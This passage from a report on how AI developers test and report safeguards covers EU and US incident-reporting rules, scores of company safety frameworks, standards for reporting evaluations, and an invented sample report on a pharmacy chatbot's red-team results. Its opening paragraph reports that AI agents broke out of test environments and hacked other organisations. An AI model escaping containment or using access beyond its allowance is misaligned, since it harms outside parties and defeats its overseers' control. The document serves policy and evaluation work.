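The first public test of these powers concerns AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that broke out of test environments in summer 2026 and hacked other organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December, and that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The AI Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether its duties cover incidents during testing. The answer matters for red teaming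 because developers do much of it on unreleased models.

The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. The report has to describe what the developer has done or plans to do in response, and the final report also has to explain what caused the incident, including any safeguard that failed. These reports give the AI Office some evidence of whether a safeguard works in real use, but only after it has failed.

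### US state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. As enacted, it applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. They generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state.

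New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the act will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July 2026 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028.

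Unlike China's standard, which includes numerical thresholds, none of these duties sets a metric for safeguards. Nor do they require a developer to run the same test before and after a change, so a developer could satisfy California's rule on modified models by summarising tests of the new version alone. Publishing a framework makes a developer's promises easier to enforce. In California a company can face a fine of up to $1 million for violating its framework, though Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. A promise only to "consider" further safeguards would be hard to violate.

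### What companies commit to in their frameworks

Many of the promises are vague. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management organisation, assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best practice from the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54%, which means much of the shortfall comes from companies not doing what their competitors already do.

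The criteria include a type of pass mark that would suit before-and-after testing. A company would choose a measurable sign of danger and commit to a measurable level of protection whenever a model shows that sign. For example, it could promise that once a model can help a novice make a weapon, the safeguards will withstand an expert red team for at least 100 hours. If the company couldn't reach that level of protection, it would pause development or deployment.

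The frameworks were rarely this specific. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Without a measurable threshold, a company can report that its safeguards improved but not that they now meet its own standard. Most frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors.

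The scores measure written commitments, not what companies do, so a company that tests thoroughly without promising to would score badly. SaferAI's criteria draw on aviation, nuclear power and other industries with decades of experience in managing risk, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They give their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can dispute any of them.

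Companies can change these commitments at any time. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions weakened commitments or made them less specific without a clear justification. When a company doesn't publish a changelog, outsiders struggle to tell whether a revision was a sensible correction or weakened the commitment. The EU's Code now asks signatories to explain every update to their frameworks, and SB 53 as enacted requires large developers to publish a justification for any material change within 30 days. The scores describe the frameworks as they stood in 2025, so anyone citing them should first check the company's current version.

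### What published results leave out

For *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Their online tool turns these into cards that show what each result leaves out. It checks whether a reader has the basic settings needed to rerun the test, how fully the benchmark is documented, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable.

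Of about 50,000 reported results, each for a combination of a model, a benchmark and a scoring rule, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting. Temperature was missing from 93.9% and the maximum response length from 95.6%. Without the temperature, readers can't tell whether a new version seems safer or more consistent than the old one only because it was tested at a lower temperature.

Developers' own reports were less complete than those of outsiders. In 180 cases, a developer and an outside evaluator had both published results for the same model on the same benchmark. The outsiders reported an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers reported none. The benchmarks were also poorly documented, and the typical one provided only 10.7% of the information on Reuel and colleagues' list.

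Outside confirmation was rare, since 98.2% of the pairs had results from only one party. Of the 181 cases where several organisations had scored the same model on the same measure, 94 showed differences above the tool's 5% threshold. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for sampling noise. The totals also cover all kinds of benchmarks, not just safety tests, and settings that a company gave only in a long PDF may be missing from the database. Still, these problems are unlikely to account for a gap as large as 96.5%.

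The cards describe what is missing after publication. The STREAM standard, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, is a checklist for developers to use while writing their reports. Version 1 covers benchmarks of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It leaves out red teaming, but many of its questions would improve a report on safeguards too:

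- Which exact model version did the company test, and which safeguards were on?
- Did anyone compare the automated judge with human graders?
- How uncertain is the result, and how many times did the company run the test?
- What result would have changed the company's conclusion, and did the company write this down beforehand?
- Did anyone involved disagree with the interpretation?

If an answer could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show the details to an independent third party and publish a statement from that party. The pharmacy could do the same with its successful attacks. STREAM's criteria cover only how well a company reports a test, so a badly designed test could meet all of them if the company described it fully.

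Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, three of the people behind STREAM, later applied it to spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro (*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, 2025). Of the 23 criteria, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report. No report met the other seven. For example, none gave a sample question or stated what evidence would have overturned its conclusions. The models are now old, and companies may have improved their reports since.

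A missing detail in a report can hide a change between models. OpenAI tested o3 and an earlier model, o1, on multiple-choice questions about faults in virology experiments, each with one correct answer, and both models scored 59%. SecureBio later tested them in its harder recommended format, in which a model has to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI's report named the format it used but didn't explain how it differed from the recommended one, so readers could easily have concluded that the two models were equally capable.

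GovAI recommends that developers report in a standard way how easily people can bypass a model's safeguards and how the model performs once someone has. The second measure matters because a jailbreak that takes three days to find but produces complete, accurate instructions may be more dangerous than one that takes an hour and produces muddled ones. GovAI also sketches a way to combine several measures into a single "safeguard level" for each deployment. Like MLCommons' grades, this level would help buyers but could hide the effect of a single change.

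### An example report

The report below assumes that the pharmacy's 1,000-prompt test compared its March and September versions. It combines results from that test and the two testers' attacks, and the remaining details are invented. Changes in rates are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

#### Medical-advice safeguards: September version compared with March version

| | |
|---|---|
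| **What changed** | The instructions now apply the medical-advice rule to text that customers paste in, such as leaflets. The chain changed nothing else. |
| **Versions** | Public website's chatbot, March and September instructions. Both used the same supplier model, filter and temperature, and the chain ran both in September. |
| **Test sets** | 1,000 prompts about separate situations, 1,000 harmless requests that mention medicines or symptoms, and 50 forbidden goals. The engineers saw none of them. |
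| **Attacker effort** | Two testers alternated between versions, with up to 20 attempts at each goal. They spent 28 hours on the March version and 40 on the September version. |
| **Pass marks, set in August** | A fall in violations with an interval that excludes zero. A rise in refusals of less than 2 points, including the whole interval. |

| Result | March | September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
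| Violations in 1,000 prompts | 120 | 90 | Down 3.0 (1.4 to 4.6); 50 prompts fixed, 20 newly broken |
| Violations in the 250 prompts about urgent symptoms | 16 | 17 | Up 0.4 (from down 2.2 to up 3.0); 5 fixed, 6 newly broken |
| Goals reached, out of 50 | 31 | 19 | Down 24 (9 to 39); 15 no longer reached, 3 newly reached |
| Average attempts per goal reached | 18 | 42 | More than doubled |
| Refusals of 1,000 harmless requests | 40 | 46 | Up 0.6 (from down 0.4 to up 1.6); 16 newly refused, 10 no longer refused |

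| | |
|---|---|
| **Failures that remain** | Testers still reached 19 goals. The test found no improvement on urgent symptoms. When the chain repeated the 20 newly broken prompts, five failed more often on the September version. All five answers approved taking an antacid with an antibiotic. |
| **Who judged the answers** | A program flagged possible violations in the prompt test, and two pharmacists checked every flag without knowing the version. They also read 300 unflagged answers from each version and found two missed violations in each sample. The counts and intervals leave out missed violations. A pharmacist judged all the attack results, also without knowing the version. |
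| **Not tested** | The phone app, languages other than English, and attacks by organised groups. |
| **Who checked the report** | A testing company, which the chain paid, reran 200 of the prompts on both versions and recalculated every figure. It did not repeat the attacks. |
| **Decision** | The September version met both pass marks, and managers approved its release. The engineers will work on urgent symptoms and the antacid answers next, and the chain will repeat all the tests after that change. |
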